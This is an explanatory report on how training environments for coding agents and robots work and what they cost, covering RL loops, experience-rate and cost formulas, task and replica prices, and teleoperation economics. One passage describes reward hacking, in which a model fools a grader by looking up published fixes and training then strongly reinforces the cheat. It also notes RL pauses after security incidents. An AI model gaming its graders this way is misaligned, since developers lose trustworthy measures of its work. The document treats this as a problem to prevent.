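# Training environments for robots and for software: how their cost and speed affect the pace of AI progress

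## How AI systems learn from experience

A training environment is a real or simulated setting in which an AI system acts and receives the results of its actions. Developers use environments to train systems for jobs that take many steps, such as finding a fault in a large program or folding a basket of clothes. For a system that writes software, the environment is usually a copy of a code project on a server, and an engineer can start thousands of copies at once and delete them afterwards. For a robot, it is a physical workspace containing the robot, or a computer simulation of one. Robots cost money, break, need people nearby and can only move so fast. How much this slows AI progress in physical work compared with software depends on how much time and money it takes to gather experience in each domain, and on how much experience a system needs.

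A *task* is one goal within an environment, with a way of judging whether the system met it. An *episode* (or rollout) is one complete attempt at a task, and a *grader* is the program, model or person that scores it. The *policy* is the trained model that turns what the system observes into its next action. People use some of these terms differently. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at AI labs and environment start-ups for the research group Epoch AI, note that the distinction between environment and task is fuzzy, and that a coding environment often holds just one task.

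### A coding agent fixes a bug

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, describe a typical set-up. Their agent is a large language model, a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with tools that execute the commands it writes. The tasks come from public Python projects. One episode runs like this:

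1. A server starts a sandbox, an isolated container that holds the project as it stood before anyone fixed the bug. The first observation is the bug report, in ordinary English.
2. The model generates an action. This might be a command that searches the files, or an edit that replaces a range of lines.
3. The sandbox executes the command and returns what a terminal would print, error messages included. This text joins the history that the model takes as input for its next action.
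4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, often dozens of times, until the model issues a "submit" command.
5. The grader runs the project's tests on the changed code. The score is 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail, minus a penalty if the episode ran past a set number of steps.
6. A training program updates the policy.

The update works by comparison. The model makes ten separate attempts at each bug, and the training program works out an *advantage* for each one:

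advantage = (score − average score of the ten) / standard deviation of the ten scores

Suppose two of the ten attempts pass. The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so each success gets +2 and each failure gets −0.5. The program then adjusts the model so that every token in a successful attempt becomes more likely and every token in a failed one less likely. This is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and Golubev and colleagues used a refinement of it. A successful attempt usually contains some pointless commands, and the update makes those more likely too. This noise mostly cancels only over many attempts, as the pointless commands turn up in failures about as often as in successes.

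### A robot folds a towel

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, applied the same loop to a two-armed robot at the company Physical Intelligence, training it to fold eleven kinds of laundry, including towels. The observation is images from three cameras (one between the arms and one on each wrist) plus the positions of the joints and grippers. The policy takes these and an instruction in words, and outputs a short run of target positions, which the arms carry out at 50 per second. The cloth shifts, the cameras capture the new state, and the policy produces the next run. An episode succeeds if the item ends up correctly folded on the stack within 500 seconds, which is enough time for 25,000 commands.

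No test suite can check whether a towel is folded correctly, so people judged whether each episode in this system succeeded. They also stepped in to correct some of the mistakes and reset the scene for the next attempt. *ALOE* (2026), which covers a similar laundry task, also relies on a person for resets. It lists failures of the kind a grader has to catch: closing the gripper on nothing, picking up several layers at once, and starting to fold before the garment is flat.

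To update the policy, Amin and colleagues trained a second model, a *value function*, to predict how many steps remain until success. If the predicted number falls by more than expected after an action, that action probably helped. They labelled actions as better or worse on this basis, retrained the policy on all the episodes with the labels attached, and ran it with the label set to "better".

### Demonstrations and reinforcement learning

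The simplest way to train a policy is imitation. A *demonstration* is a recorded example of a task done well, and training makes the policy more likely to take the recorded action in the recorded situation. Robot demonstrations usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the machine remotely. Coding demonstrations can come from a stronger model or from the model's own successful runs. Golubev and colleagues, for example, ran their starting model ten times per task and trained it on the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests. The model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bugs, rose from 11% to 20%.

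Amin and colleagues point to two limits of imitation. Errors compound, because a small slip puts the robot in a position that no demonstration covers, where the next slip is more likely. The policy also can at best match the people it copies. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) is training by trial and error, in which actions that led to higher scores become more likely. It can overcome both limits. RL raised the coding agent's score from 20% to 39%. On the varied laundry, adding RL practice on the robot more than doubled the number of items folded per hour and cut failures by about half. Both teams still started with imitation, because RL can only reinforce successes that occur.

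RL also needs many attempts at the same task, where imitation can make do with one good example. If all ten attempts at a bug fail, or all ten pass, every advantage is zero and the training program learns nothing from them. For a policy that succeeds with probability p, the chance that G attempts all get the same score is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

At a 2% success rate, the chance that all ten attempts in a group fail is 82%, so about four groups in five are wasted. The chance of at least one success rises to 73% with 64 attempts and 92% with 128. This fits Barber and Denain's interviews, in which several people wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Golubev and colleagues used 3,000 attempts per round of training in their first stage and 1,000 in their second, over more than 100 rounds, for a total of more than 100,000 attempts.

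Comparing attempts is fairest when they all start from the same point, and a software container makes that easy. In *FC-SWE* (2026), the system restores the project to its original state after a failed fix and has the model try again with the test results. Physical objects are harder for a robot to reset, since a crumpled towel never returns to exactly the same shape. A value function partly avoids this problem because it judges an action against expected progress instead of against other attempts from an identical start.

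Robot researchers also work with far fewer episodes. Amin and colleagues used four robots to collect 300 episodes per round of folding T-shirts and shorts. For laundry folding, *Value as Memory* (2026) lists 90 demonstrations, 50 episodes to warm up the reinforcement learning stage and 15 in each later round. These small numbers show that a pretrained robot policy can improve at a narrow task with little practice, but they probably also reflect what the researchers could afford.

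### The experience rate

How much experience a set-up yields per hour of clock time is a product of three terms:

E = N × s × u

N is the number of copies running at the same time, s is their speed relative to real time, and u is the share of clock time each copy spends in an episode. Repairs, charging and resets lower u.

For a physical machine, s equals 1, because cloth falls and coffee pours at speeds set by physics. A better policy may fold a towel in two minutes instead of three, but this shortens the episode and does not change s. A simulator with enough computing power can calculate an hour of motion in a few minutes, though it may need more than an hour where the physics is hard to calculate.

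N, the number of environments running in parallel, differs just as much. *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025) describes a robot learning to jump through 4,096 simulated copies running at once, in a simulator that can run thousands of robots on a single graphics processor (GPU). For software, *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives a capacity of 10,000 parallel sandboxes for agents that operate phones, computers and browsers, and *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) gives "tens of thousands" for coding. Both software figures are the developers' own figures for capacity, and a typical training run may use fewer sandboxes.

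In an example with illustrative numbers, one lab runs 100 robots for 16 hours a day. If the robots spent all of those hours attempting tasks, u would be 16/24, or 0.67. But each three-minute attempt needs a one-minute reset, which lowers u to 0.5, so E is 100 × 1 × 0.5 = 50 hours of experience per hour. A second lab runs 4,000 simulated robots at five times real time, 90% of the time, so its E is 4,000 × 5 × 0.9 = 18,000, or 360 times as much.

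The first lab can improve little without buying more robots. Perfect uptime would only double its rate, and s is fixed, so N is the limiting term. Matching the simulation would take 18,000 robots that never stop, or 36,000 at the present uptime. For the second lab, all three terms depend on computing power, and it can double N by renting a second GPU. Its limit is whether what the policy learns in the simulator also works on a real robot, which the formula does not measure.

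For short tasks, adding robots can largely make up for running at real-world speed (s = 1). A round of 3,000 episodes at 200 seconds each would take four robots almost 42 hours, not counting resets, but 3,000 robots would finish it in 200 seconds. When a single episode lasts weeks, the speed of the physical world sets a minimum time for the round, because extra machines cannot shorten an episode.

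### What a usable episode costs

The cost of one episode that is fit for training is

C = H × L / (s × u × q)

H is the hourly cost of one copy, L is the episode's length in real-time hours, and q is the share of episodes that are usable. An episode occupies a copy for L/s hours of clock time. Dividing by u charges it for the idle time that the owner pays for anyway, and dividing by q charges it for the episodes that end up in the bin. (Someone who rents by the minute and pays nothing for idle time can set u to 1.)

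Suppose a robot and its share of the staff cost $20 an hour, and the second lab's GPU costs $2 an hour, split among 4,000 copies.

| Illustrative values | 100 robots | 4,000 simulated robots |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, s | 1 | 5 |
| Share of time in use, u | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Experience rate, E | 50 | 18,000 |
| Hourly cost of one copy, H | $20 | $0.0005 |
| Episode length, L | 0.05 hours | 0.05 hours |
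| Usable share, q | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cost per usable episode | $2.50 | $0.000007 |

A dollar buys less than half an episode in the first lab and about 144,000 in the second. Nearly all of the difference comes from H, which differs by a factor of 40,000, while s and u together contribute a factor of nine. The result depends heavily on the assumption of 4,000 copies per GPU. That number suits a robot learning to jump, but it is probably much too high for a simulation that has to render camera images and calculate how cloth bends.

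The usable share q can be small in software too. If Golubev and colleagues ran all 7,249 of their selected tasks ten times each to get their 6,548 demonstrations, q was about 9%, and each demonstration took about eleven attempts. In RL, a failed attempt is still usable if another attempt at the same task succeeded. The formula leaves out one-time costs such as writing the task, which Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly priced at $200 to $2,000.

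### What sets the speed of a coding agent

A container sits idle until the next command arrives, so the agent's speed depends mainly on how fast the model generates text. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) timed two open models of about 30 billion parameters on five sets of tasks. Running the model took 71–98% of the total time, and at least 91% of the model's running time was spent generating new tokens. Each token depends on the one before it, so this part is hard to speed up within a single episode. At 30 tokens per second, the speed in one of their set-ups, generating 15,000 tokens for one attempt takes over eight minutes, not counting the time spent running tools.

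The environment can take little time compared with the model's generation. In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) measured 23 to 43 seconds for a scripted episode of 150 commands, excluding the model's time and grading. They work at Daytona, which sells sandboxes, so they have an interest in showing that the choice of sandbox matters, but even their slowest case is much shorter than eight minutes of generation.

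There is evidence on the other side. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), tools took 54–73% of the clock time for every model, because the agents spent so long executing code. The two results are compatible, since searching a file takes a fraction of a second while a heavy computation can take hours. It does change what a faster model is worth. If generation takes a share g of the episode and becomes k times faster, the whole episode speeds up by

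1 / (1 − g + g/k)

When generating text takes up 90% of an episode's time, generating it four times faster makes the whole episode about three times faster. The episode speeds up by only 29% when text generation takes up 30% of the time.

In one bug-fixing experiment in *PEARL* (2026), collecting episodes took 82% of the total RL time, even with four times as many GPUs on collection as on updating the model. Adding more agents to the same GPUs does not always raise total output (agents times speed), because raising N can lower s. When Yuan and colleagues went from 15 simultaneous agents to 25 on one set of terminal tasks, the GPUs ran out of memory for the agents' histories and had to recompute them. Speed per agent fell from 30 tokens per second to 10, and total output dropped by roughly 40%. But on a set of data-analysis tasks, tripling the agents from 5 to 15 raised total output by about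 30%. For coding agents, the GPUs that generate the text probably limit N more than the containers do, since containers are easier to add.

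## What software training environments cost

The cost formula above leaves out the one-time work of building an environment, writing tasks for it and checking that the grader works. AI labs buy much of this work from specialist companies, but they spend far more on computing power for the attempts.

### The parts and their prices

In one example from Barber and Denain, the environment is a copy of a spreadsheet program, the task is to build a pivot table of revenue by region from raw data, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. Before a lab trains an agent on the task, someone also has to check that the task is solvable and that the agent can't score highly without solving it.

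The container is probably the cheapest part of a software training environment, so each coding task can have its own. Most mathematics problems need no environment, because the model solves them without tools.

Copies of applications cost more. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts the price of a simple website replica at about $20,000. Environment companies hire overseas developers to imitate the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of these replicas. For a high-quality replica of a complex product such as the workplace chat program Slack, one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned figures around $300,000. A lab pays once and can reuse the replica for later models. Google needs fewer replicas than its rivals because it already owns Docs, Sheets and Maps. Labs often can't train on other companies' live sites. Amazon, for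 example, blocks most AI agents and has sued the AI search company Perplexity over its shopping tool.

Interviewees mostly put the price of a task, including its grader, at $200 to $2,000. Especially complex software engineering tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Data companies such as Mercor and Surge include quality control in what they charge, and the interviewees gave no separate price for it.

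If a replica costs F and supports n tasks, and each task costs T to write, the full cost per task is F/n + T.

| Illustrative environment | Replica, F | Tasks, n | Writing one task, T | Full cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code project | about $0 | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Simple website | $20,000 | 200 | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| Complex product | $300,000 | 200 | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| Complex product, more tasks | $300,000 | 1,000 | $1,000 | $1,300 |

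In the website example, the replica site costs $20,000 and its 200 tasks cost $200,000. A broken replica spoils every task that uses it, so skimping on the replica can waste more money than it saves. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many environments are useless because people use AI to hastily build buggy copies of websites.

Two founders of environment companies said independently that exclusive use costs a lab roughly four to five times as much. The markup may roughly match the sales a seller gives up, since there are so few buyers. Jerry Wu, CEO of Halluminate, which builds environments for financial work, counts four of the top five closed-source US labs as customers (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). It is unclear whether the range of $200 to $2,000 is for shared or exclusive tasks, and the difference could be large.

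### How much AI labs spend

Contracts often cost six or seven figures per quarter. At $1,000 per task, a $500,000 contract buys 500 tasks. The largest figure Barber and Denain cite comes from the news site The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

Sellers' more recent figures, which are for revenue, suggest that spending has grown quickly. Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion*, from September 2026, reports that the data company Snorkel has annualised revenue of over $350 million, up from roughly $20 million a year earlier. Snorkel also sells ordinary datasets, so environments account for only part of this. Wu told Shao that Halluminate's annualised revenue was in the mid-eight figures, or very roughly $50 million. In Kantrowitz's (2026) *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement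 Learning, Scale AI Says*, an executive at Scale AI, another large data company, says that more than half of the company's training work involved RL by February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. All of these figures are the companies' own claims, and they don't show whether labs are buying more tasks, paying more for each one, or both.

Prices may be lower than what the work costs. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic buys from many small vendors to drive prices down, and that investors help subsidise those vendors.

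Compute costs much more than environments. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A $1 billion annual budget for environments would come to $500 million over the same six months, or about 8% of the compute spending. The comparison is loose because Anthropic may have spent more or less on environments than it had discussed, and only some of the compute went to RL. If RL took a third of the compute, environments would cost about a quarter as much as the RL compute.

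### The compute behind each task

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, predicted in August 2025 that labs would soon spend a few thousand dollars on each task. They wrote this for Mechanize, a start-up that builds and sells environments, so they would profit if labs agreed. Their argument rests on an estimate of how much compute a lab uses on one task over its lifetime:

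1. An attempt at a typical SWE-bench Verified bug took about 20,000 tokens. In Mechanize's experience, attempts at frontier tasks already took around 100,000, and Epoch AI had found that transcripts were growing fivefold per year. A year of growth at that rate gives 500,000 tokens.
2. The company xAI charged its customers $15 per million output tokens for its model Grok 4. At that price, one attempt costs $7.50.
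3. With 64 attempts, a task costs $480 in one training run.
4. Labs reuse tasks across research and production runs. Five uses bring the total to $2,400.

With the August 2025 figure of 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gives $96 per run, or $480 for five runs. This matches the authors' claim that spending much less than about $500 per task was already inefficient.

Every step is a multiplication, so an error in any assumption changes the result proportionally. The table shows the result under different assumptions, with five uses unless otherwise stated.

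| Assumptions | Compute per attempt | Lifetime compute per task |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanize's own | $7.50 | $2,400 |
| 100,000 tokens | $1.50 | $480 |
| 2 million tokens | $30 | $9,600 |
| $5 per million tokens | $2.50 | $800 |
| 10 attempts | $7.50 | $375 |
| 128 attempts | $7.50 | $4,800 |
| One use | $7.50 | $480 |
| 100,000 tokens, $5 per million, 10 attempts | $0.50 | $25 |

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed lower. He put a hard software engineering task at $0.10 to $1 per attempt and 100 to 1,000 attempts, or $10 to $1,000 in total. Mechanize's 320 attempts (64 times five) fall within his range, so the disagreement is about the cost of each attempt. Greenblatt put that cost lower because labs also train on many smaller tasks that take fewer tokens, and because the prices they charge customers could easily be three times what the compute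 costs them. Dividing Mechanize's $7.50 by three gives $2.50, and an average attempt of 200,000 tokens instead of 500,000 would bring that down to $1. He thought Mechanize's forecast of spending on the average environment was perhaps ten or more times too high, though he was more sympathetic to it for some high-quality environments.

Whether to use the customer price or the lab's own cost depends on what else the lab could do with its chips. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was almost seven times its cost of serving customers, according to figures in Tom's Hardware. If that ratio applied to Mechanize's estimate, the compute for one task would cost the lab about $350 instead of $2,400, so Greenblatt's correction is right for the lab's accounts. But Anthropic also says that its customers want more compute than it has, which means it could have sold the tokens it spends on training.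 Mechanize's figure, which uses the full customer price, is therefore closer to right for a lab deciding how to use scarce chips.

Kourabi and Patel say that attempting a coding task 64 times and grading the results costs a trivial amount. At $5 per million tokens, 64 attempts to fix a bug cost only $6.40 if each uses 20,000 tokens, but under Mechanize's assumptions, 64 attempts cost $480.

A long coding attempt can cost more than a short robot attempt. A task that costs $200 to $2,000 and is used for 320 attempts adds $0.63 to $6.25 to each one. Compute adds another $1 to $7.50, for a total of about $1.60 to $14 per attempt. The imaginary robot lab in the previous section paid $2.50 for a usable three-minute episode. However, the coding attempt probably covers hours of skilled work, while the robot folds one towel, and the software lab can run thousands of attempts at once.

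### Should task spending rise with compute?

Erdil and colleagues argue that data and compute are complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. A lab that spends $2,400 on compute for a $100 task may waste most of the $2,400 if the task is bad. They therefore expect labs to raise spending per task in proportion to compute per task.

Suppose a $100 task turns 60% of the compute into useful training and a $1,000 task turns 90%. With $2,400 of compute per task, each dollar's worth of useful compute costs $1.74 with the cheap task and $1.57 with the expensive one, including the price of the task. With $240 of compute, it costs $2.36 with the cheap task and $5.74 with the expensive one. The expensive task is the better buy above $1,700 of compute per task.

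The example depends on the invented figures of 60% and 90%. If careful work raised the useful share only from 60% to 65%, the expensive task would not pay for itself until compute reached $10,700. Erdil and colleagues give no measurement of how much an extra dollar improves quality, and they need one to argue for spending in proportion rather than just spending more. I think the direction is probably right, but the size of the effect is mostly a guess.

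Labs may also be unable to spend that much effectively. Greenblatt expected spending on environments to be more like a tenth of spending on RL compute, because companies can order more chips from an established industry, while nobody knows how to scale up environment building as fast. One founder told Barber and Denain that managing experts and checking their work is harder than finding them. Another interviewee said the only thing limiting revenue was the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality. The interviewees' usual maximum of $2,000 was somewhat below the "few thousand dollars" that Mechanize expected by about August 2026, but the interviews took place several months before that date.

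### Environments that AI models build

The obvious way to cut the cost of tasks is to have software write them. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a large public collection of coding tasks, does this. The pipeline starts from about 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a code project) in 30,000 projects. It keeps those that fixed a described problem, changed more than one file and came with tests. A language model then reads each project's files and writes installation instructions, and the pipeline builds a container and runs the tests. A task is valid only if:

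- at least one test fails before the fix;
- all the failing tests pass after the fix; and
- every test that passed before still passes.

Only 21,336 tasks remain, about 5% of the starting number. That is still nearly as many as the 24,667 coding tasks from the code-hosting site GitHub that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used to train its V3.2 model. At $200 to $2,000 each, buying DeepSeek's number of tasks would have cost about $5 million to $49 million.

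SWE-smith, another pipeline, avoids the low yield by creating bugs in working code. It uses a language model to add subtle errors to functions, applies predefined edits such as swapping the two halves of an if/else statement, reverses old fixes, and combines several small bugs into a harder one. It keeps a bug if it makes at least one existing test fail. Kourabi and Patel think labs probably combine both approaches to get realistic bugs from real fixes and a large volume of artificial ones.

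These checks show that the tests can tell one known fix from the broken code, but not that the tests would accept a different correct fix or that the bug report contains enough information to find one. Artificial bugs may also differ from the ones programmers make. Even so, the bug-fixing agent in the previous section improved a lot with RL on tasks from public projects. But that agent started out weak, and many of the same tasks would be too easy for a stronger model to learn from.

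Outside coding, no archive of past work comes with tests attached. Sellers disagree about how much of the human work they can automate. Inc. Russia reports that Patronus AI, which builds simulated websites and company systems for testing and training agents, takes a fully automated approach, and that its revenue grew fifteenfold in a year. Snorkel has experts devise the tasks and grading rubrics, while AI does much of the quality checking. Its CEO, Alex Ratner, told Reuters that all data that labs find valuable will involve some human input for the foreseeable future, and will also need automation. Each company recommends the method it sells, and neither claim comes with a comparison of how well models learn from what the methods produce.

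### Where software stops being cheap

A grader that an agent can fool is worse than no grader, because training then reinforces the trick. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named this problem, known as reward hacking, as their top quality concern. A model might search for a published solution, or look up later versions of the project where the bug is already fixed. Hard tasks are especially vulnerable. If one attempt in 64 finds a loophole and the other 63 fail, the advantage formula from the previous section gives the cheating attempt about +7.9 and each failure about −0.13. Training then pushes the model strongly towards cheating. Closing loopholes takes many rounds of trying to break the grader, and people have to do at least some of that work. A solution can also pass without cheating and still be poor, since unit tests don't check whether a programmer would want to maintain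 the code.

Expert labour gets more expensive as models improve. In August 2026 Halluminate released a benchmark of 88 tasks that simulate the checks a buyer makes before acquiring a company. Deal professionals wrote and reviewed the tasks. One requires the agent to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, and to work out which instructions are still current. As an illustration, if writing and reviewing such a task took 20 hours at $150 an hour, labour alone would cost $3,000. The best of seven frontier models scored 51% on average, so models can still learn from these tasks, but they will outgrow them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once a model passes it about 70% of the time.

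Wu told Shao that the complexity of Halluminate's environments has to double roughly every six to eight months to keep challenging frontier models, which works out to growth of 2.8 to 4 times a year. If cost rose at the same rate, replacing a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $2,800 to $4,000 next year. Better tools for building environments could hold the cost down. Wu also has an obvious interest in persuading labs that they need to keep buying. Labs can save some time by licensing ready-made environments, but these also become less useful as models improve. Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* promises them within weeks rather than quarters.

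Long episodes take away much of software's speed advantage. At 30 tokens per second, an attempt of 500,000 tokens takes 4.6 hours. Patronus AI's CEO wants environments in which an agent can work for ten hours, ten days or ten weeks. If each round of training has to wait for the last one to finish, 100 rounds of ten-hour attempts take at least 42 days. With ten-day attempts they take at least 2.7 years, and with ten-week attempts at least 19 years. Extra servers, like extra robots, can't shorten these times because the rounds have to run one after another.

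To avoid waiting for slow attempts, a training program can update the model while they are still running and let them continue with the new version. Kourabi and Patel say this can double the number of updates in a given time. Developers can also split a long task into stages and score each one, so that the model gets feedback sooner. But someone then has to decide what counts as progress at each stage, and the model has more graders it could fool.

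The outcomes of some digital tasks depend on people or markets. An agent that sets prices for an online shop finds out whether it chose well only after customers buy or leave. The lab cannot reset those customers and try 63 other prices on them. Erdil and colleagues expect future tasks to include running mock e-commerce businesses, where simulated customers can respond at once and as often as needed. This training prepares the agent for real customers only to the extent that they behave like the simulated ones. Laboratory science is slow and expensive for a similar reason, because someone or something has to run the experiment.

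Containment is a newer expense. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some RL training after security incidents. The Indian Express, in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), reports that Anthropic also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Stronger isolation and monitoring cost money, and they can make environments less realistic if they cut agents off from the internet. Anthropic can use its chips for other work during a pause, because it runs everything on one shared pool of compute and has customers waiting for more. A pause therefore probably does more harm by delaying the next model than by wasting compute.

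## What an hour of robot experience costs

Labour makes up most of the cost of robot experience. When a person steers the robot, an hour of usable data costs very roughly $300 in North America, and buyers in China pay about half that or less. The robot is usually a small part of the cost, but where wages are low, an expensive robot can cost more than the labour.

### Teleoperation

A common set-up for teleoperation uses "leader" arms, which have the same shape as the robot's arms. The operator moves the leader arms by hand, a computer reads their joint angles many times a second, and the robot moves its joints to match. With a virtual reality headset, the operator instead uses hand controllers to set the gripper's position, and software calculates the joint angles needed to reach it. During teleoperation, the computer records the camera images and the robot's movements.

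*RoboDojo* (2026) describes a small collection of this kind. For each of 18 tasks, four operators split the recording of 100 demonstrations so that the policy wouldn't just learn one person's habits. To record a demonstration, an operator lays out the objects, starts the recording, steers the robot through the task, stops the recording and puts everything back. The team inspected every recording by hand. The 1,800 demonstrations total 17.9 hours, or about 36 seconds each.

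An hour of paid work yields much less than an hour of data, because only the time spent steering the robot becomes data. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PyRUA-DataFarm*, recorded 100 episodes of each of five tasks, such as stacking cups and folding a towel. Each episode took 36 to 65 seconds of the operator's time, including resets and pauses, and produced 11 to 28 seconds of data. Some set-ups need a second person. The robot demonstrations in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) required two people per session, and each person-hour yielded 14 minutes of footage.

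Operators are also slow. In *RoboPaint* (2026), trained operators took 2.6 times as long to move an object with a robot as by hand, and up to 5.3 times as long for harder tasks such as folding clothes. Each hour of footage therefore contains fewer completed tasks, and the number depends heavily on the task. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports about 48 seconds per demonstration, including resets, or 75 an hour. For tasks that need two robots to work together, *Duet* (2026) reports 228 seconds per success, or about 16 an hour.

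Finally, some recordings are unusable. Zhang and colleagues assume that a collector discards 20–30% of episodes. The newsletter article *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* describes a data-collection site in the Chinese province of Shandong where time spent on a failed recording doesn't count towards a worker's daily quota.

### What the hardware costs

Robot prices range from under $1,000 for arms that hobbyists can print themselves to over $200,000 for mobile manipulators (wheeled robots with arms) such as the PR2, according to *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (Felix and Yanase, 2026). Felix and Yanase are developing a cheap robot, so they have a reason to stress how expensive the others are.

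Most data collection uses mid-priced equipment. Robotics Center (2026), a robot data vendor, prices a popular two-armed rig at $20,000 to $25,000, including a pair of leader arms, and a single research arm, such as the Franka FR3 or the UR5e, at $15,000 to $50,000. A station also needs a table and fixtures, and arms that move heavy things quickly may need a safety enclosure, which costs $1,000 to $8,000.

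Humanoids used to cost much more than research arms, but some are now in the same price range. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* gives average selling prices as high as $200,000 in 2024. The Chinese maker Leju sold 577 of its Kuavo humanoids in 2025 at an average of 308,100 yuan, or about $45,000. Unitree's small G1 costs $16,000 according to Live in the Future, a weaker source. These are different machines, so the figures don't show how far the price of any one model has fallen.

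### The price of a usable hour

Suppose a US company runs a two-armed robot station for one eight-hour shift a day, 250 days a year, which comes to 2,000 paid hours. The arms, cameras, table and enclosure cost $30,000 and last three years.

| Part of the cost | Assumption | Per paid hour | Per usable hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $30,000 over 6,000 hours | $5 | $20 |
| Repairs | $4,000 a year | $2 | $8 |
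| Floor space and power | $4,000 a year | $2 | $8 |
| Operator | $40 an hour | $40 | $160 |
| Supervision and quality review | 45% of operator cost | $18 | $72 |
| Total | | $67 | $268 |

The last column comes from the cost formula in the first section, C = H × L / (s × u × q). H is $67, L is one hour, and s is 1 because the robot runs in real time. If the operator spends 50 seconds on each episode and records for 20 of them, the robot is recording for 40% of the time spent on episodes. Breaks, breakdowns and changes of scene take up a sixth of the shift, so u is 0.4 × 5/6, or one third. The company discards a quarter of its recordings, so q is 0.75.

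C = $67 × 1 / (1 × 1/3 × 0.75) = $268

A paid hour yields 15 minutes of usable data, so the company pays every hourly cost four times for each usable hour. A usable hour contains 180 episodes of 20 seconds, and processing them at $0.30 each adds $54, which brings the total to $322.

The example takes its wage, supervision rate, discard rate and processing cost from the central assumptions in an estimate by Zhang and colleagues. Its costs for repairs and floor space are guesses. There is little public data on repairs, though a pitch on the site of the start-up investor Y Combinator includes a complaint about teleoperation platforms that "break often". Zhang and colleagues estimate about $290 per usable hour for labour and processing alone, with a range of $190 to $520. They made the estimate with the help of an AI model and took three of the inputs from Robotics Center. They also propose replacing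 teleoperation with synthetic data, a method that looks better if teleoperation is expensive. At the other extreme, *SUN* (2026) assumes a labour cost of $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage. That wage would reduce the example's total to about $130.

Cheaper robots would barely reduce the cost of a usable hour. Free hardware would save $20, while doubling the share of time spent recording would save $134. A $200,000 humanoid would add about $113, and probably more for repairs. A company that wants cheaper data should therefore work on faster resets and fewer failed recordings before looking for a cheaper arm.

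The imaginary robot lab in the first section paid only $50 per usable hour because its robots practised by themselves and shared their staff. Someone still has to be nearby to stop a robot before it hits something, but one person can watch several robots. Teleoperation takes at least one person per robot. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* reports that AgiBot, a Chinese humanoid maker, has at least one collector for each of the 200 robots at its facility, and that the Shandong site has 33 collectors for 31 robots.

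### Idle robots in China

Zhang and colleagues got a quote of about 800 yuan ($117) per hour for teleoperated data in China, and the newsletter gives a going rate of 500 to 1,000 yuan. The newsletter's calculation suggests that data factories may be selling below cost, even though collectors in China earn only 21 to 26 yuan an hour.

The cost per hour depends on how much data each robot produces. A reporter who visited AgiBot's facility in June 2025 saw one station record about 200 clips a day. At AgiBot's average of 10.7 seconds per clip, that is about 36 minutes of data. At this rate, labour costs 265 to 416 yuan per usable hour, and a Leju humanoid adds 473 yuan if it lasts three years, for a total of about 740 to 890 yuan.

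The facility as a whole did much worse. It had recorded just over a million clips in nine months, or about 3,700 a day. Across 100 robots, that is less than seven minutes of data per robot per day, which raises the cost to between 3,990 and 4,800 yuan ($580 to $700) per usable hour. Wages are so low that the robot costs more than the labour at both this rate and the busy station's.

The newsletter's higher figure is probably too high because it includes pay for a collector to stand beside every idle robot all day. If the collectors moved to other stations or stayed at home, labour would cost about the same as at the busy station, and the total would be about 2,800 to 3,000 yuan. The nine-month average also includes the facility's start-up period. But even the corrected figure is about three times the top of the going rate, so utilisation matters a lot.

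The American example looks optimistic compared with the busy station, whose 36 minutes is less than a third of the example's two hours of usable data per shift. If its stations produced usable data at AgiBot's rate, the American company would pay about $890 per usable hour before processing.

### From trial and error to human operators

Robots haven't always needed one operator each. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, a 2016 paper by Levine, Pastor and colleagues at Google, between 6 and 14 arms practised picking up household objects from bins. Each arm reached into its bin, closed its gripper, checked whether it was holding anything and dropped any object back in. This reset the scene, so the arms could practise for hours with little help. The researchers used the results to train a neural network to predict from a camera image whether a movement would end in a successful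 grasp.

Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues at Google extended this with reinforcement learning in *QT-Opt* (2018). Their model predicted whether each movement would eventually lead to a successful grasp, instead of just whether the next grasp would succeed, so the robots learned to push objects apart before picking one up, and to try again when an object slipped. They picked up objects that weren't in the training data in 96% of attempts.

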